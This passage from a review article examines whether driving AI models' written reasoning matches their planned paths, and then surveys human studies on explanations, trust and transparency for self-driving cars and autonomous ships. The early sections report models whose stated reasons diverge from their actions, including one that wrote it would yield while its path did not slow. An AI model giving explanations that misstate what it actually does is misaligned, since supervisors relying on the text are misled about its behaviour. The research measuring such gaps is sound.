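*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for Alpamayo-1.5. The researchers replaced the model's text with reasons for incompatible manoeuvres, and the path did not change at all. They tested only one scene, so the results from 349 events are better evidence of how the model usually behaves.

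Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models questions about causes in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would have continued if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, against 45.8 per cent for guessing. Across the models, accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to path error (a correlation of −0.1). Good answers are therefore a poor guide to which model drives well, but the correlation doesn't show whether any particular model acts on its own text.

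### When the text and the path disagree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models moved in the direction stated in their unedited text. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo-1.5 matched its text in only 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about the rate expected from a coin toss.

AutoVLA's text therefore matched its path most often, even though the text's meaning had little effect on the path. This is probably because the model also receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which can determine both. Agreement scores can't show whether the path follows the text or both follow the instruction.

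The Alpamayo figures may make those models look worse than they are. The test compares the stated direction with the side where the path ends. Many of Alpamayo's stated movements are small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

In another experiment, the team erased an object that the model had given as a reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new text no longer mentioned the object, which is evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path did not always change with the text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed roughly the same. However, the researchers did not change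 the record of the car's recent movement, so if the car had already begun to move around the truck, the model could have continued that movement even with the truck erased.

### Does reasoning improve driving?

Developers also argue that training models to reason in words makes them drive better. NVIDIA compared versions of Alpamayo-R1 on difficult scenes by measuring how far the best of six predicted paths was from the human driver's. The average error was 0.994 metres for a version that produced only paths, 0.928 for one that also named manoeuvres, and 0.868 for one that wrote full reasons. The version that named manoeuvres without giving reasons for them therefore achieved about half of the improvement.

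NVIDIA also had the model drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios. The car left the road in 11 per cent of them, against 17 per cent for the version that did not write reasons. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the margins of error were two to three percentage points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the distances were almost identical, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. Writing the reasons took 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needed to produce a path.

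*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) reports larger gains from a model that considers the possible consequences of its planned manoeuvre and revises the plan before producing a path. Path accuracy improved by up to 17.6 per cent and safety measures by 20.5 per cent. But *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), another study of counterfactual reasoning, found that it mainly changed which actions the models favoured and did less to connect their reasons to what was visible in the images.

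Written reasoning could improve a model's driving without explaining its actions. Learning to write about construction barriers may teach a network to represent them better, and the decoder could use those representations without using the text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that faster models may keep the performance gains of training on written reasoning but lose the connection between the reasoning and the action. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning and found signs of a weak connection. The paths often improved even when the text stayed the same or got worse.

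Foutter and colleagues then trained their own model with a reward for consistency. It passed all five checks in 61.4 per cent of the German scenes, 18 percentage points more than the model trained only to reduce path error. Its average path error was about 4 per cent higher, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17.

They expected the benefit to appear in rare situations, so they used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes. Their model's text and path were both appropriate in 7.6 per cent of cases (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. These numbers are too small to establish that one model is better, and the edited images were unlike anything in the models' training. In one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that the car would yield, but the path it produced steered without slowing down. A safety driver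 who relied on the text would have expected the car to brake.

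## Do explanations help passengers and drivers?

Explanations usually help people understand why a car acted, but they raise trust much less reliably. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and videos in which researchers write the explanations themselves and the car drives well.

Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 road studies from January 2015 to January 2023 to see what designers of autonomous ships could learn from them. In a typical study, people experience automated driving with and without explanations and then fill in a questionnaire. The median experiment had 40 participants. Fourteen papers used driving simulators, eight used videos filmed from the driver's viewpoint, and a few used virtual reality or sequences of images. All but one relied on questionnaires, and four also collected physiological data, such as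 eye movements. The exception recorded a driving instructor's spoken thoughts in real traffic and did not test explanations on passengers.

The table gives the results for the four outcomes that the studies measured most often.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 14 | Significant increase in five; increase that depended on timing or perceived risk in two; no significant effect in six; no effect in one |
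| Preference for automated driving | 7 | Significant increase in four; non-significant increase in two; no effect in one |
| Understanding | 6 | Increase in all six |
| Anxiety | 5 | Significant fall in one; non-significant fall in three; non-significant rise in one |

### Problems with the counts

The text of the review says that four of the five studies found a significant fall in anxiety, but its table shows only one, and the abstract agrees with the table. There is therefore little evidence that explanations make people less anxious.

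The figures for trust include two studies that don't concern people riding in a car. One of the five significant increases comes from a survey of 30 people about software that detects intrusions into a car's computer systems. The other study, which found no significant effect, measured pedestrians' trust in a car with a display on the outside. Of the remaining twelve studies, four found a significant and unconditional increase. One of those four had only 18 participants and used a questionnaire that its researchers devised.

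The results on understanding are more consistent, but the evidence is weaker than Ranjan and colleagues suggest. They call all six increases significant, although their table lists no significance test for the largest study, which had 2,586 participants. Five of the six studies used questionnaires that the researchers wrote themselves. If a questionnaire asks people whether they understood the car, someone who confidently misunderstood it can score as high as someone who understood it.

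A test with right and wrong answers avoids that problem. In *Why Not Explain?* (2021), 101 people assessed driving events with the help of different types of explanation, a task that Omeiza's *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes as a quiz. Explanations that named a cause improved people's understanding and their performance on the task, but did not directly improve trust.

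Small samples make the non-significant results hard to interpret. Suppose an explanation really does raise trust by half a standard deviation, and an experiment gives it to 20 of 40 participants. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32

The measured difference must be about twice that, or 0.64, to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.5, a moderate benefit, only about one in three experiments of this size would find a significant difference. Experiments in which everyone tries both versions are more sensitive, but a list of non-significant results still can't show that explanations leave trust unchanged.

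### "Car is braking" or "obstacle ahead"

One of the best-known experiments compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested 64 university students in a simulator at Stanford, built from part of a Ford Mustang. The students drove a 12-kilometre course, and the car braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalking pedestrian. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", and a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". A fourth group heard nothing. (Koo and colleagues call the first message "how" information, but it describes what the car is doing.)

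Of the four groups, the students who heard only "Car is braking" strayed over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason did so least often, 1.06 times on average. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only the action encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, even for the steering, which it did not control.

In a study by Koo and colleagues, student drivers liked the message "Obstacle ahead" best. They also rated the car higher on a scale combining "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable" when the message gave a reason, which the researchers interpret as greater trust. The researchers write in their abstract that giving a reason also improved driving, but it did so only in comparison with the message "Car is braking". Among students who heard nothing about the car's action, hearing the reason made no difference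 to how often they left the road.

Drivers who received the combined message drove most safely but had the most negative feelings, perhaps because they had more to take in. A company that chose its messages based on customers' preferences could therefore choose a less safe one.

However, the evidence for safer driving is fragile. Koo and colleagues tested six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a significant effect only on leaving the road. If the messages had no effect on anything and the six measures were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

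1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

A common correction for six tests is to require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. The published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011 (the paper states 0.01), so the result narrowly misses this threshold. The statistics on feelings also contain errors. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 where the test statistic implies about 0.02, and its averages run opposite to the scale it describes.

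### Explaining a request to take over

A Level 3 car sometimes has to ask its driver to take control, and repeated requests could undermine trust. Körber, Bengler and Prasch (2017), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, tested whether explaining a request afterwards would help. Forty people each experienced three takeovers in a simulator, some with more obvious causes than others. Half received an explanation for the requests. All rated their trust before and after each takeover, and their acceptance of the system before and after the whole drive.

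The team analysed the ratings with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF = P(data | explanation has an effect) / P(data | it has no effect)

For trust, Ranjan and colleagues list values of 0.32 and 0.31, which means the ratings were about three times more likely if the explanation had no effect than if it had one. For acceptance, the values were 0.36 and 0.42, so the ratings were less than three times more likely if there was no effect. Researchers usually treat a factor of three as the border between weak and moderate evidence, so the "no effect" in the review's table overstates the evidence.

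The evidence on understanding was much stronger. The Bayes factor was 14.71, meaning the data were almost 15 times as likely if the explanation helped as if it did not. But the study measured perceived understanding, so participants could have been wrong about how well they understood the system.

An explanation can reasonably improve understanding without increasing trust. A driver who learns that the software failed because lane markings were faded knows more about the car, but has no reason to trust it more on the next badly marked road. The explanation would be useful if it led the driver to get ready to steer there, but ratings of general trust don't measure that.

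### Before or after the manoeuvre

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, varied the timing of explanations. Thirty-two people sat in a Nissan saloon surrounded by screens, which simulated a Level 4 car that never needed them to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, each with three unexpected events, such as a police vehicle approaching.

On one drive the car gave no explanations. On another it explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third it explained them within a second after acting. On the remaining drive it gave its reason and asked for permission, and did not act if the person refused.

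Trust was highest when the car explained its actions in advance, and significantly higher than when it stayed silent (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked permission (p = 0.04). But having an explanation was not enough to raise trust, because when Du and colleagues averaged the two drives with explanations before or after the action, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for the silent drive (p = 0.48).

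Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations after the fact don't seem to do much. The takeover experiment by Körber and colleagues supports this for trust. But their participants reported understanding the system better, so explanations after the fact may still be worth giving.

Asking permission had mixed results. When participants ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the drive where the car asked permission about as high as the one with explanations in advance. But they rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the car that announced its plan (p = 0.041). Ranjan and colleagues list five studies that compared timings, and explaining afterwards did not produce the most trust in any of them. Announcing the action produced the most trust in two studies, asking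 permission did in two others (one of which had only eight participants), and the two approaches tied in the fifth.

Du's experiment has a design flaw, because each type of drive had its own three events, according to the published list. For example, a truck stopped abruptly ahead on the drive with explanations afterwards, while the car slowed for an oversized vehicle on the drive with explanations in advance. An abrupt stop may be more alarming whatever explanation the car gives. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but that doesn't separate the effect of the explanations' timing from the effect of the events.

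Seven seconds' notice is also possible only for some decisions. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 97 metres in that time. It can announce a new route or a lane change that far ahead, but it can't give that much notice before braking for a child who has just run into the road. In an emergency, any explanation has to come during the braking or after it.

### Anxiety and mental effort

Du and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on anxiety, whereas an earlier experiment by Koo's team had found that explanations given in advance reduced it. Du and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Koo's participants were driving when the car overrode them, which is alarming without an explanation, while their own participants were only riding.

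Explanations could also tire or distract people. Du and colleagues measured mental workload with a standard questionnaire that asks about effort, frustration and time pressure, and found no significant difference between the four drives (p = 0.09). The study had only 32 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Ranjan and colleagues report that a study with 340 participants found a significant increase in workload. The extra effort may be acceptable for a passenger with nothing else to do, but a driver who may need to brake within a second has less attention to spare.

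### When the explanation is wrong

The experiments by Koo, Körber and Du used correct explanations. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) also tested wrong ones. Each of its 232 participants watched simulated driving videos of nine scenarios, each 10 to 30 seconds long, with explanations both on the dashboard and in speech. They saw every scenario in three versions with identical driving. One version gave a correct explanation, one gave the wrong reason, and one gave both the wrong action and the wrong reason.

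Suppose the car brakes for a pedestrian. The correct explanation is "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The version with the wrong reason mentions a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The version with both errors is that the car is merging right because of a cyclist. The table shows average ratings out of 10, except where it gives percentages.

| Response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
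|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

All the differences between versions were statistically significant. Confidence and satisfaction fell by almost another half point when the action the car wrongly announced would have caused an accident.

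Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising that people lost confidence in the driving when the driving had not changed. Whether they were wrong to lose confidence depends on how the explanation was produced. If it accurately reports what the planner used, the word "cyclist" means that the perception software misclassified a pedestrian. A passenger should take that seriously, because the same fault could later cause a crash. If a separate text generator wrote the explanation, the error reveals little about the driving, so it is a poor reason to lose confidence. The participants could not tell which kind of system they were watching, and most passengers couldn't either.

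The experiment also covers only errors that people can see, such as a pedestrian described as a cyclist. An explanation counted as correct if it matched what was on the road, so passengers would probably rate one that fit the scene but misstated the car's reason for acting as highly as a true one.

The experiment had no version without an explanation, so it can't show whether a car whose explanations are sometimes wrong should give none. Its design may also have exaggerated the effect of errors, because people who see the same scene three times with different captions are likely to guess that the study is about the captions. Two-thirds of the explanations they saw were wrong, far more than any company would tolerate in a product.

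A wrong reason reduced comfort more in scenes that participants considered difficult to drive, and less in those they considered dangerous. The drop may have been smaller in dangerous scenes because participants were already uncomfortable there, even when the explanation was correct.

### How specific should an explanation be?

The explanation "vehicle ahead" is right whether the object is a car, a van or a motorbike, but the more specific "van ahead" would reveal if the self-driving car had misidentified it. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) investigated this trade-off with 39 people, who each took three automated drives of about four minutes in a virtual-reality simulator.

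On one drive the spoken explanations were vague, with pedestrians called "road users" and traffic lights called "traffic signs", and no mention of the lights' colour. The explanations on the other two drives were specific. On one of these drives, 1 of 22 explanations contained an error, such as calling a car a van, and on the other, 12 of 24 did. One of those 12 was that the car was moving because the traffic light was off, when it was green. The researchers added errors only to the messages, and the car always drove safely.

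During each drive, participants could press a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterward, they rated their feelings on a seven-point scale.

| Average response | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
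| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Anxiety and button presses were significantly higher on the drive with many visible errors than on either of the other drives. The urge to take over was significantly higher on that drive than on the one with vague explanations, but did not differ significantly between the two drives with specific explanations.

Vague explanations scored 4.89 for safety and mostly accurate specific ones 4.93. The difference was not significant, so the data don't support the abstract's claim that vague explanations made people feel less safe by hiding errors. An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023), also reports that neither level of detail was clearly better for safety or anxiety, and that more people thought about taking over when given specific explanations. Both papers and the simulator study in Omeiza's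 thesis had 39 participants, so all three accounts may describe the same people and should not count as independent confirmation.

Vague messages sound the same whether the perception software is good or bad. If the software behind the third drive had really misclassified half the objects it detected, its maker could have switched to "vehicle" and "road user" without saying anything false, and passengers would probably have felt about as calm as they did with an accurate system.

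Whether that is acceptable depends on the listener. A passenger who can't take control gains little from hearing that the car mistook a van for a bus if the mistake doesn't affect the driving, but a safety driver needs to know. One participant said that the errors made them keep checking the vehicle's decisions when they would rather have looked at the buildings. This checking spoils the ride for a passenger, but a supervising driver should do it if the software can't tell a pedestrian from a cyclist.

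### Why higher trust is a poor goal

When a car makes mistakes, an explanation that raises trust can make the driver less likely to correct them. Researchers therefore distinguish trust from calibrated trust, which matches the system's reliability. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues warn that strong trust in automation can reduce attention and situation awareness, and that drivers who have been doing something else may respond poorly when they have to take over.

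An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose a supervised car deals correctly with 95 of 100 hazards, and the driver must intervene in the other five. With display A, drivers report high trust. They never intervene unnecessarily, but they catch only one of the five failures. With display B, they report lower trust. They intervene unnecessarily twice and catch four failures. A simple measure of calibration is

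P(driver relies on car | car is right) − P(driver relies on car | car is wrong)

Display A scores 100 − 80 = 20 percentage points, and display B scores 98 − 20 = 78. Display A would score higher on a trust questionnaire, even though it leaves four failures uncorrected and B leaves one.

Researchers can use a measure like this only if the car sometimes fails. Koo's car braked when it should, Du's car drove sensibly, and Körber's car signaled when it needed the driver's help. In the experiments by Kaufman and by Omeiza, the car drove correctly even when its explanations were wrong. Drivers in such experiments can trust the car completely without bad consequences.

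Ranjan and colleagues describe a 2018 study that comes closer to what is needed. Thirty participants supervised a partly automated car, and some received an explanation of the system's limitations, including that it might fail to detect a hazard. When the system then failed to act, those drivers reacted faster and steered more safely. The explanation covered what the car could not do, rather than why it had just done something. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite a compatible result on takeovers, in which drivers quickly adjusted their trust when the car clearly demonstrated its limits.

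Other behavioural measures are harder to interpret. In one simulator study, explanations increased trust, and people spent less time watching the road and did better on a separate visual task. The researchers treated reduced monitoring as a sign of trust. This is a benefit in a car that can drive itself, because people can read or work, but it would be a concern in a Level 2 car, which the driver must supervise. In the study with a display on the outside of the car, pedestrians who trusted the vehicle more began to cross sooner, which is safe only if the vehicle is going to stop.

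Researchers can also ask people to predict what the car will do, as the studies of OCTET and CW-Net did. A prediction can be right or wrong, so people can't score well just by feeling confident. The best test would include situations in which the car is about to make a mistake, because when a car usually drives well, someone who always predicts good driving will usually be right.

The choice of participants can distort measurements of trust, as can the artificial safety of a simulator. Six of the studies that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed recruited from technical institutes, where participants tended to trust the technology before the experiment began.

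Measuring trust makes more sense for passengers in cars that need no driver. Passengers without controls can't fail to intervene, and it is reasonable for a company to offer them comfort. But they still decide whether to get in, and perhaps which company's car to take. An explanation helps with that decision if it leads people to trust a reliable car more than an unreliable one, whereas vague messages can keep them equally calm in both.

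## What do ship's officers and remote operators need to know, and does showing it help them?

If a ship's officer or remote operator misjudges an autonomous ship, it may turn into another vessel's path with nobody ready to stop it, whereas a passenger without controls can misjudge a self-driving car and come to no harm. These supervisors need information that helps them decide whether a manoeuvre should go ahead much more than information that makes them comfortable. In the largest simulator experiment described below, navigators had better situation awareness when a collision-avoidance system showed more of its working, but they also took longer to understand it. Another study found a tendency towards passive decisions.

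### How supervising a ship differs from riding in a car

Most of the road experiments involved one person in one car, and participants needed no special training, whereas ship's officers hold licences and work in teams. An officer who is unsure about an approaching ship calls the master (the captain), so the same explanation may have to be useful to both the officer, who has followed the encounter from the start, and the master, who has just reached the bridge.

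Officers also usually have more time than drivers. Ships in open water can detect each other twenty minutes or more before they meet, whereas Koo's students heard a message about a second before the car braked. The difference is much smaller in a harbour or canal.

A remote operator may be responsible for several ships at once. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), which covers 100 studies, describes a concept in which one operator supervises up to six ships in quiet open water. The operator checks each ship once an hour, for about ten minutes. In interviews for *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), experts imagined being a captain ashore responsible for ten ferries.

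On the six-ship schedule, an operator who stops watching a ship returns to it 50 minutes later. Two ships heading straight for each other, each at 15 knots, cover the 12 nautical miles between them in 24 minutes, so a whole encounter could begin and end between two checks. The operator therefore depends on alarms and has to make sense of a situation they haven't been watching. Zhang and colleagues add that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

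A remote operator can't feel the ship move and sees it through a data link, which can delay or degrade the video. In one bridge-simulator study that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator had radar alone in one condition and radar with a narrow camera view in another. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. If the link fails completely, the ship can't send an explanation or wait for approval, so the operator needs to know beforehand what it will do.

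The COLREGs leave more to judgement than many traffic rules do. A car must stop at a red light, but the COLREGs require ships to act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", without fixing a distance, so two competent officers might turn at different moments. If a system explains a turn by citing the crossing rule, the officer still doesn't know why three miles was early enough in that traffic.

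### Do findings about cars apply to ships?

Ranjan and colleagues argue that it is logical and practical to transfer knowledge from cars to ships because the effect of explanations on trust is a fundamental question for all autonomous vehicles, including ships. But the question can have different answers for cars and ships, and the experiments they reviewed concerned road vehicles, not autonomous vehicles in general. They acknowledge that ship crews navigate as a team, that ships have a narrower and better-trained group of users, and that failures have different consequences. Their argument is more convincing for some of their findings than for others.

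They recommend that a ship explain an action and then ask the seafarer to accept or reject it. Asking permission had mixed results on the road, and one of the experiments there, with only eight participants, found that giving people the decision increased their cognitive workload. The case for asking is stronger at sea, where the officer is responsible for the ship and often has minutes to answer, but it is weaker for a remote operator with six ships. Madsen and Kim (2024) also include the ability to choose otherwise in their description of "AI decision transparency" in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, which says that alternative decisions should be easy to carry out.

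The advice to explain before acting suits ships better than cars, since there is usually more time to explain. Ranjan and colleagues also suggest telling seafarers about a system's limitations, since drivers who knew that their car might miss a hazard reacted faster when it did. Those drivers were supervising the car, so their task resembled an officer's, but they were reacting to a sudden failure. An officer more often has to notice over several minutes that the system has misread a situation.

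Ranjan and colleagues consider understanding especially important, and it increased in all six road studies that measured it. They cite interviews in which maritime experts closely associated trust in an autonomous system with awareness and understanding of it. That association doesn't show that better understanding would increase officers' trust, and in road studies better understanding often didn't increase trust.

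Maritime papers can also cite findings about cars without identifying them as such. Zhang and colleagues write that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. One of the three sources they cite for this appears to be the review of road vehicles by Ranjan and colleagues, because they also cite that source for a list of statistical tests that matches the one in the review. A reader could easily mistake the statement for an independent finding about ships.

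The lessons about research methods transfer more easily. Ranjan and colleagues recommend realistic simulators, abnormal situations and suitable participants, and none of that advice depends on whether the vehicle is a car or a ship.

### Different users, different explanations

Trust also depends on more than explanations. Officers would be right not to trust a ship with a failing radar, even if it explained every turn clearly and accurately. According to Ranjan and colleagues, *Trustworthy versus explainable AI in autonomous vessels* (Glomsrud and colleagues, 2019) argues that trustworthy AI is a broader concept than explainable AI, and that trustworthiness depends on giving different users the types of explanation they need.

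*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Veitch and Alsos, 2021) sets out what different users need from milliAmpere2, an eight-metre electric ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. Its passengers may know nothing about navigation. For them, the designers compare the ferry to a lift, because passengers press a button to call it and it takes them across. Passengers also want confirmation that the ferry has detected other objects and will avoid them.

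People in kayaks and small leisure boats need to know that the ferry has detected them. Crews of larger vessels need clear information about its intentions, so that neither vessel waits indefinitely for the other to move. The manoeuvre itself can convey some of this information. *Autonomous ships and the COLREGS* (2019) starts from the goal that an autonomous vessel should behave just like any other ship, and an early, obvious turn to starboard needs no accompanying message.

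Veitch and Alsos say the ferry's operators need to know the system's current state and intentions, where automatic control ends and human control begins, and when to intervene. They accept that people can use AI successfully without knowing its inner workings. An operator can, for example, supervise a ferry without knowing how its neural networks classify a kayak. But the operator can't tell from the system's state and intentions whether it has a good reason for a manoeuvre, and may need to know the reason to decide whether to intervene.

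### One crossing encounter in three layers

Koen van de Merwe, a researcher at DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, has worked with colleagues on what such an operator's screen should show. Their paper *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (2023) organises this information using a four-stage model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out.

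van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues turned the stages into screen designs in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023). Their designs start with the decision, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all. Further layers work backwards to the analysis and then to the raw information. The last stage of the model has no layer because it involves only execution.

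Their published example is a head-on encounter, but the same layers would work for a crossing. Suppose an autonomous ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another motor vessel, 4 nautical miles to the east and 4.3 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. If r is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity,

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

If the other vessel's position relative to the autonomous ship is r = (4, 4.3) nautical miles and its relative velocity is v = (−12, −12) knots, the two will pass about 0.2 nautical miles apart in 21 minutes. The autonomous ship has the other vessel on its starboard side, so it must give way. An immediate 30-degree turn to starboard would take it behind the other vessel, and they would be about 1.7 nautical miles apart at their closest.

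| Layer | What the screen would show | Problem a supervisor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track, turning 30 degrees to starboard; "GW" for give-way; current and next course and speed | The ship plans to hold its course or turn to port |
| Analysis | The other vessel in red, labelled as a crossing motor vessel, with its CPA and TCPA; a fishing boat near the new track in orange; the directions in which the ship has room to manoeuvre | The system has classified the crossing vessel as overtaking, or has disregarded the fishing boat |
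| Information | Every detected object and its type; the status of the sensors | A boat visible on video is missing from the screen, or a sensor has failed |

The analysis layer provides most of the information needed to explain a turn. It shows which vessel made the turn necessary and how the system classified the encounter. It doesn't show why the planner chose 30 degrees rather than 20, or why it turned rather than slowed down. In the head-on example by van de Merwe and colleagues, the ship plans a 12-degree turn to starboard. The rules require a change large enough for the other vessel to notice. An officer who sees the planned turn on the screen might reasonably ask whether 12 degrees is enough, but couldn't find out from the screen.

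The information layer helps when the system hasn't detected anything to explain. Zhang and colleagues list five ways an event can unfold under remote supervision. The system may detect the problem and propose a solution, which the operator either accepts or rejects, or it may detect the problem but have no solution. The other two possibilities are that only the operator detects the problem or that both miss it. The system can't explain why it ignored a small boat it failed to detect, but an operator who compares the list of detected objects with the video may see that the boat is missing from the list.

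Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that showing all the layers all the time would probably overload the operator. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that adjusts the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and to the operator's estimated workload. This could prevent overload but also hide the analysis layer in a crisis, when the operator most needs to check it. The system would have to estimate workload correctly, and operators would have to learn to use a screen that keeps changing.

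### An experiment with 34 navigators

The layers came from a series of studies collected in van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. He and his colleagues reviewed 17 earlier articles on transparency, observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor needs to know, and developed the screens with five navigators. In a 2023 presentation, van de Merwe quoted the review's finding that, for people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, transparency had a promising effect on performance without adding to mental workload.

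A navigator created 70 realistic traffic situations in a desktop simulator for testing the screens. They included head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and some with no risk of collision. In the complex ones, obstacles such as a buoy limited where the ship could go. The ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel, and the team left out bad weather and technical failures.

van de Merwe and colleagues report the experiment itself in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024). Thirty-four navigators interpreted what an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system showed them in 16 traffic situations. The situations had two levels of complexity, and the screens had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

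More transparency improved navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened reading times, whatever the screen showed. But transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, so navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in difficult traffic.

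This experiment did include reasons, or at least the analysis behind the decisions. Its result is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, because people who can see a system's reasoning have an advantage when tested on how well they understand it. The experiment shows that navigators could find and use the information in complex traffic, but judging whether the reasoning was sound is a harder task.

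Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the screen showed its reasoning. This may help explain why their workload didn't increase, since people can keep their effort steady by taking more time, if they have it.

The delay matters most when there is little time to act. Suppose that reading the reasoning takes ten seconds longer. In the crossing example, the vessels approach each other at about 17 knots, so they get about 90 metres closer in that time, which hardly matters because they started almost six nautical miles apart. But when a ferry is crossing a 100-metre canal, ten seconds could be long enough for a kayak to move into its path. The team advises care in extending the approach to time-critical applications.

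An operator monitoring several ships could also run short of time in open water. If three raise alarms at once, the third has to wait while the operator reads about the other two. The experiment concerned one system at a time, so its finding on workload may not apply to a control room monitoring six ships.

### What navigators preferred, and how they decided

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested a different set of layers on nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show what the system was doing and why. The team measured participants' situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which researchers typically stop a simulation at intervals, hide the displays and ask questions with right and wrong answers.

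Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee where the ships would be, which is projection, the third level of situation awareness. But the layers did not improve awareness equally across the three levels, and the team observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

The preference makes sense, since an officer has to judge where the ships will be several minutes from now. It also suggests that navigators may value seeing what comes next more than knowing the reason for it. But a convincing projection may be partly why people become passive. If a screen shows the ship passing safely behind another vessel, an officer has little incentive to work out the encounter independently, even though the projection might rest on a wrong assumption, such as that the other vessel will hold its course.

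These results are less favourable than those of van de Merwe's experiment, although he was also on this team. Part of the difference may be due to the tasks. His navigators had to interpret the system's information, so they had to pay attention to it. Navigators who also have to decide what to do can accept the system's plan instead of making their own decision. The two experiments also used different layers and measures, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explains the results.

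*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023), an earlier simulator study, gave navigators much less information. Its mock-up drew a suggested route on an electronic chart, either to avoid a collision or to keep the present course and speed. The researchers then asked the navigators how trustworthy and interpretable the system was and how to improve it. The route showed the intended action but not the reason for it, so the study could find out what further information navigators wanted, but not whether having it would have changed their decisions.

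### What captains and officers said about an assistant

The survey in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) had more participants, and more experienced ones, but a less realistic task. It collected 66 complete responses from maritime professionals and students. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and 31 of the 62 who reported their experience had more than six years at sea.

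Respondents looked at chart images and described what they would do, then saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant". One scenario was a clear encounter, and the other was more ambiguous, with four other vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. The assistant was not a working AI. The researchers prepared its output themselves and made sure it was always right.

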